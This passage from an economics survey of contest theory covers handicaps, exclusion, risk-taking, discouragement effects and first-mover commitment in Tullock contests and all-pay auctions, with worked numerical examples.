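| All-pay auction | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.050 |

In the last column, effort rises and then falls as luck matters less. Moving from r = 0.7 to r = 1 makes a one percent increase in effort count for 43 percent more. But it also raises the favourite's chance of winning from 83 to 91 percent, which reduces p_1·p_2, a measure of how close the contest is, by 40 percent. Together, these changes reduce both players' effort by 15 percent.

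As r varies, the formula peaks at θ ≈ 4.7, where the favourite wins about 82 percent of the time. The peak is at r = 0.67 when the cost ratio is 10, but it would be at r ≈ 3.8 when the ratio is 1.5, and the formula no longer applies there.

The formula stops applying when the underdog would rather withdraw. The underdog's expected payoff is p_2·V·(1 − r·p_1), so a pure equilibrium exists only if r·p_1 is at most 1. The limit on r falls from about 1.54 at a cost ratio of 1.5 to about 1.08 at a ratio of 10. Withdrawal is not a pure equilibrium either, because the favourite would then cut their effort and the underdog would re-enter.

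The problem gets worse when a prize depends on several battles, because a small disadvantage in each makes overall victory unlikely. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* shows that with three battles, r must be at most 1/2 to guarantee a pure equilibrium for every cost ratio and every prize rule that treats the players alike.

### Handicaps

Suppose the organiser can multiply contestant i's impact by a weight a_i, as in Riis and Clark's formula. When r = 1 and luck multiplies effort, the organiser can apply this weight by multiplying the contestant's performance by a_i. The weights change each contestant's chance of winning, p_i, but the formula for each contestant's spending is still r·p_i·(1 − p_i)·V. Since p(1 − p) is largest at one half, an organiser with two contestants gets the most effort from both by making their chances equal. This requires a weight of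 (c_2/c_1)^r on the underdog.

In the lottery contest with costs of 1 and 1.5, a weight of 1.5 raises the favourite's effort from 0.24 to 0.25 and the underdog's from 0.16 to 0.167, a total gain of only 4 percent. With costs of 1 and 10, levelling the contest triples total effort, from 0.091 to 0.275. Once the organiser has levelled the contest, each player's effort is rV/(4c_i), so less noise raises it, up to r = 2. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) find in *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* that offsetting the initial inequality between two players still maximises total effort when the organiser also controls what they learn about the prize.

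With three or more contestants, full levelling is no longer best. Fu and Wu found the optimum by working backwards: they chose the winning probabilities that maximise total effort, then calculated the weights that would produce them. If κ contestants are active in a Tullock contest, the best probabilities are

p_i = ½·[1 − (κ − 2)·c_i / (c_1 + … + c_κ)].

In the earlier lottery contest, a newcomer with a marginal cost of 2 joins the pair with costs of 1 and 1.5. Total effort is 0.444 without weights and 0.481 with weights that equalize the contestants' chances of winning. It is highest, at 0.486, when the chances are 39, 33 and 28 percent, from the strongest contestant to the weakest. The best weights leave stronger contestants somewhat likelier to win because they give more effort for the same spending.

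The best probabilities do not depend on r, but the weights needed to achieve them do. Here are the weights for the three contestants, with the strongest contestant's weight set to 1.

| Decisiveness | Cost 1 | Cost 1.5 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| r = 0.4 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| r = 0.2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

At r = 0.2, the organiser should favour the strongest contestant. Luck matters so much that extra effort barely improves this contestant's chances, and they need help to win even 39 percent of the time. At r = 0.4, the middle contestant gets the largest weight. Fu and Wu also construct a case with ten contestants, outside the Tullock family, in which the strongest should be the least likely to win.

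An organiser maximising total effort should always keep at least three contestants active if possible. When two contestants have even chances, p(1 − p) is flat, so giving a third a tiny chance barely reduces the others' effort. But if only the winner's effort matters, as when a firm trains candidates for chief executive and the losers leave, Fu and Wu find that only the two strongest should compete, with the stronger one still more likely to win. In a lottery contest with costs of 1 and 1.5, the stronger should win about 55 percent of the time.

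A head start is a poor way to help the underdog in a lottery contest, because it improves their chances without any effort on their part. Fu and Wu prove that an organiser can always replace it with a weight that keeps everyone's chances the same and gets more effort. In *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, Franke, Leininger and Waser report that head starts get more effort than weights in the all-pay auction. When the favourite's cost of effort is 1 and the underdog's is 1.5, a weight that cuts the favourite's score by a third makes the two players equally strong and raises total effort from 0.556 to 0.833. Requiring the favourite to win by a margin of just under 1/3 instead raises it to almost 0.889, because the favourite adds the margin to the effort they would otherwise have made and the underdog behaves as before.

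These calculations assume that everyone knows everyone's strength. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Favoritism in asymmetric contests*, considers a strong and a weak contestant who each know only their own strength. Giving the weak one a head start still raises total effort. Reducing the strong one's score by a fixed percentage may or may not raise it, depending on how the two differ. Combining the two methods is generally best.

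*Costly Participation and Default Allocations in All-Pay Contests* (Shelegia and Wilson, 2022) studies contests in which taking part has a cost and someone may receive the prize even if nobody competes, as when a contract stays with the current supplier unless a rival bids. An organiser facing two identical players then does better by making them unequal and charging only one of them to take part. This makes the other more willing to enter and compete hard.

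An organiser can sometimes treat unequal players identically without reducing effort. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests*, the organiser can't weight efforts and can only choose how the prize depends on the number of battles won. Suppose there are three battles, r = 1/3, and the favourite wins each battle with probability p_1. Under majority rule, a battle decides the prize if the players split the other two, which happens with probability 2·p_1·p_2. If the favourite has to win all three, a battle decides the prize if the favourite wins the other two, which happens with probability p_1². The second rule produces more effort only if p_1 is above 2/3, or equivalently if the underdog's marginal cost is more than eight times the favourite's. For any odd number n of battles, with r no higher than 1/n, identical treatment doesn't reduce effort as long as the cost ratio is at most e², or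 about 7.39.

### Excluding contestants

In an all-pay auction, an organiser may do better by barring the strongest contestant altogether. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, proposed this *exclusion principle* for a politician who collects contributions from lobbyists and gives a favour to the largest contributor. If the two strongest participants value the prize at v_1 and v_2, expected contributions are

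(v_1 + v_2)·v_2 / (2v_1).

Suppose three lobbyists value the favour at 100, 40 and 36. If all three can compete, the weakest stays out and the politician expects 28 in contributions. The lobbyist with a value of 40 contributes nothing 60 percent of the time, so the strongest can usually win cheaply. Without the strongest, the other two are closely matched, and expected contributions rise to 34.2.

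The argument depends on the absence of noise. If the same three lobbyists competed in a lottery contest, all would contribute, for a total of 31.9. Barring the strongest would reduce the total to 18.9. Fu and Wu cite Fang's 2002 result that the organiser of a lottery contest never gains by excluding anyone. Fu and Wu find that any exclusion should start with the weakest when the organiser can also set weights.

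Even without noise, there is a better remedy than exclusion. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, observe that the exclusion result depends on the politician giving the prize to the highest bidder. If the strongest lobbyist must instead win by a margin of just under 60, the gap between the top two values, expected contributions rise from 28 to about 88. The politician needs to know only the top two values to set this rule. Under it, excluding the strongest lobbyist never raises contributions, but excluding the middle one can. If only the lobbyists with values of 100 and 36 compete and the margin is nearly 64, contributions reach about 88.5, though the strongest then wins 82 percent of the time and the payment looks more like a bribe.

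*Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) reverses the exclusion principle by using a different kind of noise. Each contestant's performance comes from either a good or a bad distribution, and effort, such as time spent looking for a competent subcontractor, raises the probability of the good one. When two contestants have the same pair of distributions, moving from the bad one to the good one raises a player's chance of winning by the same amount whatever the rival does. Neither player's effort therefore depends on the other's, and the strong player doesn't slacken against a weak opponent. If excluding one of three contestants raises effort at all, the organiser should exclude the weakest.

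### Contestants who choose their own risk

So far the rules or the task have fixed the amount of luck, but contestants can often choose how much risk to take. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive. One entrant, *Cycloped*, was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable. Another, *Novelty*, was a new design that might have been exceptionally powerful or failed completely. A third, *Rocket*, won. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) uses this example to introduce a model in which each player chooses an effort x at cost c(x), then can add any random term with a mean of zero at no extra cost, as long as output can't be negative. The player with the highest output wins.

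With two players and a single prize of 1, equilibrium output is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2x. Against such a rival, a player's chance of winning is proportional to output, so it depends only on average output, which is the player's effort. An extra unit of effort adds 1/(2x) to the chance of winning. If marginal cost rises with effort, both players choose the effort at which this equals c'(x). For n players the condition becomes

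x·c'(x) = 1/n.

When effort x has a cost of x²/2, two players who can add risk each exert effort of 0.707. If they couldn't add risk, they would be in an all-pay auction and would randomise their effort, with an average of 0.943. In this example, the freedom to add risk reduces average effort by a quarter.

The condition doesn't depend on how the organiser divides the prize money among the ranks. The division does matter when players can't choose their risk. Three such players with the same quadratic cost exert an average effort of 0.707 if the winner takes everything, and 0.785 if the top two share the prize equally. A single large prize encourages players to aim for an exceptional result, so they vary their effort more. Their expected cost is 1/n under either division, and because marginal costs rise, more variable effort lowers the average. Players who can add risk to their output can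 vary it without varying their effort, and they exert 0.577 under either division.

If marginal cost falls with effort, players prefer to vary effort directly and add no further risk, and a winner-take-all prize produces the most effort. Kim and colleagues prove that it also does so when marginal cost switches once between rising and falling. But a winner-take-all prize makes output more variable, so an organiser who dislikes risk may still want to share out the prizes.

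Organisers who want to pick the ablest contestant may fail because a weak contestant can gamble on a lucky result. Fang and Noe (2018) find in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* that low standards and small fields can improve selection, since a low standard gives contestants less reason to gamble. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) find in *Less Risk, More Effort* that players who overestimate their own ability may take less risk than rational ones, and when they do, they may also work harder.

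## How effort changes when the rivals are unequal

In the lottery contest with marginal costs of 1 and 1.5, both players exert slightly less effort than they would against a rival with the same cost. The favourite exerts 0.24 instead of 0.25, and the underdog 0.16 instead of 0.167. The favourite holds back because the underdog is doing little, while the underdog holds back because the favourite is doing a lot.

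### Complements and substitutes

In a lottery contest, extra effort by a player who exerts x against a rival's y raises the chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)². Differentiating that rate with respect to y gives its response to the rival's effort:

(x − y) / (x + y)³.

Whether more effort by the rival raises or lowers the value of the player's extra effort depends only on which of them is exerting more effort. If the player's effort x is greater than the rival's effort y, the value rises, and the rival's effort is a *strategic complement*. If x is less than y, the value falls, and the rival's effort is a *strategic substitute*. When efforts are equal, a small change in the rival's effort doesn't affect the player's incentive.

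The marginal gain from effort also equals p(1 − p)/x, where p is the player's chance of winning. For a given x, the rival can affect this gain only by changing how close the contest is. Extra effort by a trailing rival makes the contest closer and raises the gain, while extra effort by a leading rival does the opposite. In the example, the favourite's marginal gain is 1. If the underdog went from 0.16 to 0.18, it would rise to 1.02, so the favourite would want to do more. If instead the favourite went from 0.24 to 0.26, the underdog's marginal gain would fall from 1.5 to 1.47, which is below the underdog's marginal cost, so the underdog would want to do less.

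The two chances of winning add up to one, so the cross-derivative for one player is always minus that for the other. Two rivals can't both treat each other's effort as a complement. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, calculate the cross-derivative for the general Tullock contest,

r²·x^(r−1)·y^(r−1)·(x^r − y^r) / (x^r + y^r)³,

which is also positive exactly when x is greater than y, whatever the value of r. (They also construct contests in which the interaction runs the other way.)

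### Where the best response peaks

A player with marginal cost c responds to a rival's effort y with √(y/c) − y, as long as this is positive. The slope of this best response is

1/(2√(cy)) − 1,

which is positive for y below 1/(4c) and negative above it. At y = 1/(4c), the best response is 1/(2c) − 1/(4c) = 1/(4c), the same as the rival's effort. The player therefore works hardest against a rival who exactly matches them. To the left of the peak the player is ahead and treats the rival's effort as a complement. To the right, the player is behind and treats it as a substitute.

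The favourite, whose marginal cost is 1, responds with the most effort when the underdog's effort is 0.25. The underdog, whose marginal cost is 1.5, responds with the most effort when the favourite's effort is 0.167. In equilibrium the underdog's effort is 0.16, where the favourite's best-response curve is rising with a slope of 0.25. The favourite's effort is 0.24, where the underdog's curve is falling with a slope of −0.17. If the underdog's effort rose by 0.01, the favourite would want to do about 0.0025 more. If the favourite's effort rose by 0.01, the underdog would want to do about 0.0017 less. These opposite reactions determine whether a player who moves first should choose more effort or less.

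### Kirkegaard's general family

Dixit established this pattern for the logit and probit forms but thought that little could be said about the cross-derivative in general. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, shows that quite a lot can be said in a model where effort changes the probability distribution of a player's performance and the best performance wins. He assumes that the distribution has two properties but doesn't otherwise specify it.

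One condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property, under which a better performance is always stronger evidence of high effort. The other is the *no-upward-crossing* condition, which Chade and Swinkels introduced in work on incentives for a single worker. If a performance must clear a high bar, a little more effort helps someone already working hard more than someone doing little, who will probably fail anyway. If the bar is low, the person doing little gains more. The condition requires the ratio of the hard worker's gain to the other person's gain to rise with the height of the bar.

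Normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1 satisfies the condition. With a bar at 2, extra effort raises the chance of clearing it at a rate of 0.40 for someone who exerts effort of 2 and 0.24 for someone who exerts effort of 1, a ratio of 1.65. With a bar at 1, the rates are 0.24 and 0.40, a ratio of 0.61.

In a contest the rival's performance is the bar, which suggests why the condition matters. The proof is short. Let F(t|x) be the probability that a player with effort x performs below t, let f be the density, and let a subscript x mean the derivative with respect to effort. Contestant 1's cross-derivative is

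∫ F_x(t|x_2)·f_x(t|x_1) dt,

and contestant 2's is the same with the efforts swapped. The no-upward-crossing condition is equivalent to f_x/F_x being higher at higher efforts, for every t. If x_1 is greater than x_2, it follows that F_x(t|x_2)·f_x(t|x_1) is greater than F_x(t|x_1)·f_x(t|x_2) for every t, because F_x is negative at both efforts and their product is positive. Contestant 1 therefore has the larger cross-derivative. Since the two add up to zero, contestant 1's is positive and contestant 2's is negative.

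The family includes the best-of-many-tries model, the two-player contest with exponential luck, and rank-order tournaments in which the logarithm of luck's density is concave, as it is when luck is normally distributed. Chade and Swinkels know of no distribution commonly used in economics that violates their condition. Kirkegaard's own mixture model, in which neither of two players reacts to the other, is a borderline case.

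It is possible to reverse the pattern, but the example that Kirkegaard gives is a mild one. Its winning probability works out as

1/2 + (x − y)/3 − xy(x − y)/90,

for efforts up to 0.48. The favourite now treats effort as a substitute, and best responses can fall and then rise. But the cross-derivative is never larger than 0.011 in size, while the marginal gain from effort is about 1/3, so the players hardly react to each other at all.

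The results also require each player to have a single best response to every effort the rival might choose, which holds if costs rise steeply enough. There is then at most one equilibrium in which both players exert effort and neither randomises. The results do not cover the all-pay auction, where players must randomise.

A full hump also requires that each player be able to produce any distribution of performance that the other can. A head start prevents this. Suppose a rival in a lottery contest has a head start of 0.3, so their impact is 0.3 plus their effort. A player with a marginal cost of 1 works hardest against an impact of 0.25, which is less than the rival has before making any effort. The player is therefore always the underdog, and their best response only falls as the rival's effort rises.

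### Discouragement and disparity

Kirkegaard derives three effects of inequality from the shape of the best responses, and each holds something different fixed.

The *individual discouragement effect* is the tendency of a player whose own characteristics are fixed to work hardest when the equilibrium gives them an even chance of winning, and less hard against anyone stronger or weaker. In the lottery contest, a player with a marginal cost of 1 exerts an effort of 0.25 against an equal, but only 0.222 against a rival with a marginal cost of 0.5 or 2. The stronger rival exerts 0.444 and the weaker one 0.111, which are above and below the rival effort of 0.25 at which the player's own effort peaks.

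The other two effects concern what happens to both players when one of them changes. Suppose an unequal contest becomes more unequal because either the underdog gets weaker or the favourite gets stronger.

| Marginal costs | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favourite's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.400 | 60% |
| 1 and 2 (weaker underdog) | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 67% |
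| 0.75 and 1.5 (stronger favourite) | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.444 | 67% |

A weaker underdog exerts less effort, and so does the favourite, who treats effort as a complement. This is the *collective discouragement effect*. A stronger favourite exerts more effort, and the underdog responds by exerting less. The gap between them widens and the favourite wins more often, which Kirkegaard calls the *collective disparity effect*. The last two rows have the same ratio of costs and the same odds, but total effort falls in one and rises in the other.

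An organiser who wants more effort from everyone can therefore offer the underdog a bonus for winning, because the favourite will then work harder too. If winning is worth less to the favourite, the contest becomes more even, but the favourite puts in less effort. Moving from the last row of the table to the first lowers the favourite's chance of winning from 67 to 60 percent and total effort from 0.444 to 0.4.

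The individual effect also helps explain why a two-player contest draws the most effort at even odds in Fu and Wu's model. Both players are then at the peak of their best responses. Kirkegaard warns that multiplying a player's impact by a weight leads to exactly even odds only because the ratio form is scale invariant. In other contests, a small change in the underdog's weight at even odds barely changes the favourite's effort but can still raise the underdog's, so the organiser does better to leave the odds uneven.

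### Rivals with different kinds of luck

So far both players have been subject to the same kind of luck. But one of two rival product developers, for example, may take unusual approaches and get more variable results. Kirkegaard finds that best responses still have a single peak in such contests, but the peak need not come at even odds.

Suppose that contestant 1's performance is exactly equal to effort, while contestant 2's also includes a random term. This term has the extreme-value distribution behind the logit form, shifted so that its mean is zero. The prize is 2, and effort x costs contestant i an amount c_i·x²/2. If d is contestant 1's lead in effort, contestant 1 wins with probability

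G(d) = exp(−exp(−(d + 0.577))).

Another unit of effort by either contestant is worth 2·g(d), where g is the slope of G. The table shows the equilibrium when c_2 is 1 and c_1 varies.

| c_1 | Contestant 1's effort | Contestant 2's effort | Contestant 2's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.720 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.736 | 62% |

Between the second row and the third, the underdog gets weaker and the favourite works harder, contrary to the collective discouragement effect. Contestant 2's effort rises until contestant 2 wins 63 percent of the time, because g peaks there. Up to that point, contestant 2 is a favourite who works harder when the rival works less.

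In the first row, the contestants' luck differs but they make the same effort, because an extra unit of effort raises either contestant's performance by one unit and is therefore equally likely to change the result. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022), in *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, show that efforts are also equal in a broad class of two-player contests in which skill and effort combine to produce output and the players' skills come from different distributions.

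Kirkegaard objects that equal efforts depend on luck having only one source. Suppose performance is η·x + ε, where x is effort and both η and ε are random. A player whose η tends to be low gains less performance from each unit of effort, so two players with the same costs and prize can be expected to choose different efforts.

He recovers the collective effects under stricter conditions. The players must have the same cost function, and one of them must value the prize at least as much as the other, perform better at any given effort, and respond more to extra effort. That player then works at least as hard as the other. Whenever they work strictly harder, they are a favourite who treats effort as a complement. Even under these conditions, a player may not work hardest when the odds are even, so levelling the contest is generally not the best policy.

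### More than two contestants

With more rivals, fewer players treat a rival's effort as a complement to their own. In a lottery contest where player i exerts effort x_i and total effort is X, player i's cross-derivative with respect to any one rival's effort is (2x_i − X)/X³. This is positive only if player i exerts more than all the others together and so wins more than half the time. Three equal players therefore all treat each other's effort as a substitute. Kirkegaard finds that when all contestants in his family of contests face the same kind of luck, the less likely winner of any pair treats the other's effort as a substitute, while the more likely winner may treat it as a substitute or a complement.

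The prizes also affect who works harder. In *Player strength and effort in contests*, Giebe and Gürtler (2024) find that in contests with at least three players, stronger players exert more effort than weaker ones if only the winner gets a prize, but less if everyone except the loser gets one.

### Does inequality lower total effort?

Economists often argue that inequality makes the underdog give up, that the favourite then relaxes, and that total effort falls. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, call this the standard story and argue that it has no robust basis in theory, at least for contests held in a single round. (Longer contests have a separate discouragement effect, which Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study: even equal rivals become unequal once one of them pulls ahead.)

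Adding up the two equilibrium efforts in a lottery contest with a prize of 1 gives a total of

1 / (c_1 + c_2).

Total effort depends only on the sum of the two players' marginal costs, so inequality that leaves the sum the same affects only how the effort is divided. Total effort is 0.4 whether the marginal costs are 1.25 and 1.25 or 1 and 1.5. The equal players exert 0.2 each, while the unequal ones exert 0.24 and 0.16 respectively.

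The result is different when the players are unequal in how much they value the prize. If effort has a marginal cost of 1 and the players' values are v_1 and v_2, total effort is v_1·v_2/(v_1 + v_2), which is half the harmonic mean of the values. Total effort falls as the values move further apart around a fixed average, from 0.5 when both are 1, to 0.469 when they are 1.25 and 0.75, and to 0.375 when they are 1.5 and 0.5.

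These two results are consistent, even though a marginal cost of 1.5 has the same effect on effort as a prize value of 2/3, because they compare the unequal players with different equal pairs. Players with marginal costs of 1 and 1.5 exert a total effort of 0.4, the same as two players who each have the average cost. If the same players are instead described as having prize values of 1 and 2/3, the comparison is with two players who each have the average value, 5/6, and who exert a total of 0.417, or 4 percent more.

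The effect of unequal costs also depends on the type of contest. In a rank-order tournament with a prize of 1, normally distributed luck with σ = 1 and effort costs of c_i·x²/2, two players with c_i = 1.25 exert a total effort of 0.451. Players with c_i of 1 and 1.5 exert 0.469, so here the same spread in costs raises total effort.

Drugov and Ryvkin show that this ambiguity is general when equal players would exert more effort if both became stronger. Total effort then depends on some average of the two strengths, such as the arithmetic or harmonic mean. Whether inequality appears to raise or lower effort depends on which average the comparison holds fixed. For the usual kinds of average, one can always find a comparison that gives either answer, although some would be hard to justify in practice.

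The effect of inequality is easier to isolate when only relative ability matters. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* describes a lottery contest in which ability multiplies effort inside the success function. Two equally able players each exert effort equal to a quarter of the prize, whatever their ability. If one is 1.5 times as able as the other, each one's effort falls to 0.24 of the prize, and both efforts fall further as the ratio rises. This fits the standard account exactly, but Drugov and Ryvkin find that among commonly used models only this one and its equivalents do.

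They also have a counterexample, in which a player's relative strength τ multiplies that player's effort and divides the rival's. If the difference in luck is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, contestant 1 wins with probability

1/2 + (τ·x_1 − x_2/τ)/2.

With a prize of 1 and effort costs of x²/2, the efforts are τ/2 and 1/(2τ). Total effort is 1 for equal players (τ = 1) and rises to 1.025 when τ = 1.25. The increase is small, and the example works only if luck varies a lot. In Drugov and Ryvkin's own version, luck varies half as much, so the weaker player would do better to make no effort.

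Kirkegaard agrees that inequality between rivals has no robust effect on total effort, but points out that his collective discouragement effect preserves part of the standard account.

Sports economists generally believe that, for a given average ability, closer matches are better. Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, questions this and notes that contests can be made more equal without changing average ability, either by moving resources from one player to another or by sorting players into groups by ability. The effect of moving resources is uncertain for the reasons above. Sorting changes whom players face but not how strong they are, so the individual discouragement effect applies. Suppose two players have a marginal cost of 1 and two have a marginal cost of 1.5. In lottery contests, two mixed pairs exert a total effort of 0.8, while pairing players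 with equal costs raises the total to 0.833. The same reasoning applies to any two-player contest in Kirkegaard's family where each player can match the other's distribution of performance.

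## Committing effort before the rival

In a simultaneous contest, the favourite would benefit if the underdog reduced their effort, and the underdog would want to do so if the favourite increased theirs. But the favourite can't use this, because the underdog chooses without seeing the favourite's effort. *Commitment* lets a player influence the rival's choice by fixing their own effort irrevocably beforehand, for example by paying for a year's advertising in advance. The rival then sees that effort and responds to it. Dixit asked whether a player who commits should choose more or less effort than in the simultaneous contest.

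### The gain from a small commitment

Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, describe Dixit's model as a contest between two players for a fixed prize that both value equally. Suppose player 1 commits to an effort x_1, and player 2 sees it and chooses the best response, x_2(x_1). Player 1's payoff u_1 now depends on x_1 twice, once directly and once through the rival's response. If player 1 commits to slightly more effort, the payoff changes at the rate

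∂u_1/∂x_1 + (∂u_1/∂x_2)·x_2'(x_1).

The first term is the direct effect of player 1's effort. In the second, ∂u_1/∂x_2 measures how much the rival's effort hurts player 1, and x_2' is the slope of the rival's best response.

At the efforts of the simultaneous contest, player 1 is already playing a best response, so the first term is zero. More effort by the rival always lowers player 1's payoff, so ∂u_1/∂x_2 is negative, and the sign of the slope x_2' determines whether player 1 gains by committing to more effort or less. If player 1 is the favourite, the underdog treats effort as a substitute and the slope is negative. The product is then positive, and the favourite gains by committing to more effort than in the simultaneous contest. If player 1 is the underdog, the favourite treats effort as a complement, the slope is positive, and the underdog gains by committing to less. Dixit's result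 is that favourites overcommit and underdogs undercommit.

In the earlier lottery contest with marginal costs of 1 and 1.5, each extra unit of effort by the favourite makes the underdog do 0.167 less, and each unit less from the underdog raises the favourite's payoff by 1.5. The favourite's payoff therefore rises at a rate of 1.5 × 0.167 = 0.25 as it commits to more effort. The underdog gains by committing to less effort. Each unit it cuts makes the favourite do 0.25 less, and each unit less from the favourite raises the underdog's payoff by 1, so the underdog's payoff also rises at a rate of 0.25.

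### How far to go

The derivative gives only the direction. To find the best commitment, substitute the follower's best response into the leader's payoff. A follower with marginal cost c_j responds to x_i with √(x_i/c_j) − x_i, which brings total effort to √(x_i/c_j). The leader then wins with probability √(c_j·x_i) and expects

√(c_j·x_i) − c_i·x_i.

The leader's expected payoff is largest at x_i = c_j/(4c_i²). The best effort is 1.5/4 = 0.375 if the favourite commits first and 1/(4 × 2.25) = 0.111 if the underdog does.

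| Order of moves | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.480 |
| Favourite first | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Underdog first | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.167 | 0.389 |

When the favourite commits first, they exert much more effort and win 75 percent of the time instead of 60, but end up only slightly better off. The underdog loses most of their payoff. When the underdog commits first, their chance of winning drops from 40 to 33 percent, but their effort falls from 0.24 to 0.167, and this saving outweighs the lower chance of winning. The favourite responds by reducing their own effort too, and gains far more than they would by committing first.

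The formula for the leader's effort holds as long as the follower's marginal cost is less than twice the leader's. Beyond that, the leader does best to commit just enough effort that the follower exerts none. For example, if the leader's marginal cost is 1 and the follower's is 3, the leader commits to an effort of 1/3, the follower's best response is zero, and the leader keeps 2/3 of the prize's value after effort costs.

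Dixit discusses applications to sport, oligopoly and rent-seeking. The last column of the table matters most for rent-seeking, because money spent competing for a privilege produces nothing. Baik and Shogren (1992), in a comment on Dixit's paper, point out that the social cost of the contest rises when the favourite commits first and falls when the underdog does.

The same numbers can describe an oligopoly. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, observes that the payoffs of a lottery contest are also the profits of firms in a market where the price equals 1 divided by total output. Effort corresponds to output, and the marginal cost of effort to the cost of making one more unit. Two firms with unit costs of 1 and 1.5 that choose output at the same time sell at a price of 2.5. The price falls to 2 if the lower-cost firm commits first and rises to 3 if the higher-cost firm does.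 Both firms prefer the second order, which is the worst for their customers.

Kirkegaard finds that, in his family of noisy contests, Dixit's conclusions always hold when both players face the same kind of luck but can fail when the luck differs. In the earlier example where luck affects only one contestant's performance, that contestant can be the favourite and still want to work less when the rival works more. Such a favourite should undercommit, and the underdog should overcommit.

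### Two equal players

If both players have the same marginal cost, each player's best-response function peaks at the simultaneous equilibrium. The slope x_2' is therefore zero there, both terms of the derivative are zero, and a player gains nothing by committing to slightly more or less effort.

A zero derivative can mark a minimum as well as a maximum, however. The follower works hardest against an equal, so if the leader departs from equality, up or down, the follower eases off a little. That helps the leader. The cost to the leader is that their own effort is no longer the best one against the follower's original effort. In a Tullock contest with a prize of 1, a marginal cost of 1 and decisiveness r, the second derivative of the leader's payoff at the simultaneous equilibrium is

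−4/r + 2r.

The first term is the loss from moving away from one's own best effort, and the second is the gain from the rival's easing off. The loss outweighs the gain when r is below √2 (about 1.41), but above that even a small commitment is worthwhile. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, credits this exception, for r between √2 and 2, to a 1999 comment on Dixit by Baye and Shin.

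Possajennikov proves that neither of two equal players can gain from a commitment of any size if additional effort has constant or diminishing impact, as it does in a Tullock contest with r up to 1. He draws the curve of all effort pairs that give the leader the same payoff as the simultaneous contest. The follower's best-response curve touches this curve only at the simultaneous equilibrium and otherwise stays on the side where the leader earns less. In the lottery contest, for example, a leader who commits to effort x expects a payoff of √x − x, which is largest at the simultaneous effort of 0.25.

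For the remaining values of r, between 1 and √2, small commitments don't benefit the leader but large ones can. With r = 1.2, two equal players who move together each exert 0.3 and expect 0.2. A leader who commits to 0.64 drives the rival out, because any positive effort would give it an expected loss. The leader keeps 0.36. Driving the rival out is better for the leader than moving together once r is above about 1.08, so the local result is a poor guide to contests even slightly more decisive than a lottery.

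### Who chooses to go first

The table shows that both players prefer leading to moving together, but the favourite likes following best. Economists used to defend the assumption of simultaneous moves by arguing that the preference for leading would make all players act as early as possible. That argument fails because the favourite would rather wait for the rival to move.

Baik and Shogren, and independently Leininger in 1993, added a stage in which each player decides whether to act early or late. Both players then learn the order and choose their efforts accordingly. If both pick the same period, they move simultaneously. The payoffs in the example are as follows, with the favourite's first.

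| | Underdog early | Underdog late |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite early | 0.36 and 0.16 | 0.375 and 0.0625 |
| Favourite late | 0.444 and 0.167 | 0.36 and 0.16 |

The underdog does better by acting early whatever the favourite does. If the favourite acts early, the underdog avoids facing an overcommitted rival, and if the favourite waits, the underdog gets to lead. The favourite then earns 0.36 if it also acts early and 0.444 if it waits, so it waits and the underdog leads. Both players are better off than under any other order. The same ranking holds for every pair of unequal marginal costs in a lottery contest.

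Nitzan (1994), in *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests*, says Leininger's finding refutes the presumption that rent-seekers always compete to move first. In Leininger's contest, the weaker player may be weaker because they value the prize less, because their effort counts for less, or both.

In an all-pay auction the favourite has even more reason to wait. An underdog with a marginal cost of 1.5 will never exert more than 2/3, and a favourite with a marginal cost of 1 who moves second can always profitably exert slightly more. The underdog therefore exerts no effort, and the favourite wins with almost none. A favourite who moves first must exert 2/3 to keep the underdog out, which leaves a payoff of 1/3, the same as in the simultaneous auction. Konrad and Leininger found in 2007 that the player with the lowest cost typically moves late in all-pay auctions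 with any number of players.

A commitment to low effort is hard to keep, which is one weakness of the timing result. A favourite who exerts 0.375 and then sees the underdog exert 0.125 will wish they had stopped at 0.229, but they can't recover the difference. An underdog who exerts 0.111 and then sees the favourite exert 0.222 will want to raise their effort to 0.163, and often nothing prevents it. Leading therefore benefits the underdog only if something stops them from adding effort later, such as a closing date for submissions or a budget that is already used up.

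The result also depends on a fixed prize. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi study contests in which effort shrinks the prize, as when two neighbours divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. Suppose each has one unit of resources, the winner of a lottery contest takes all the output, and output is √((1 − x_1)(1 − x_2)), where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts spent on fighting. If they choose at the same time, each spends half their resources on fighting and has an expected payoff of 0.25.

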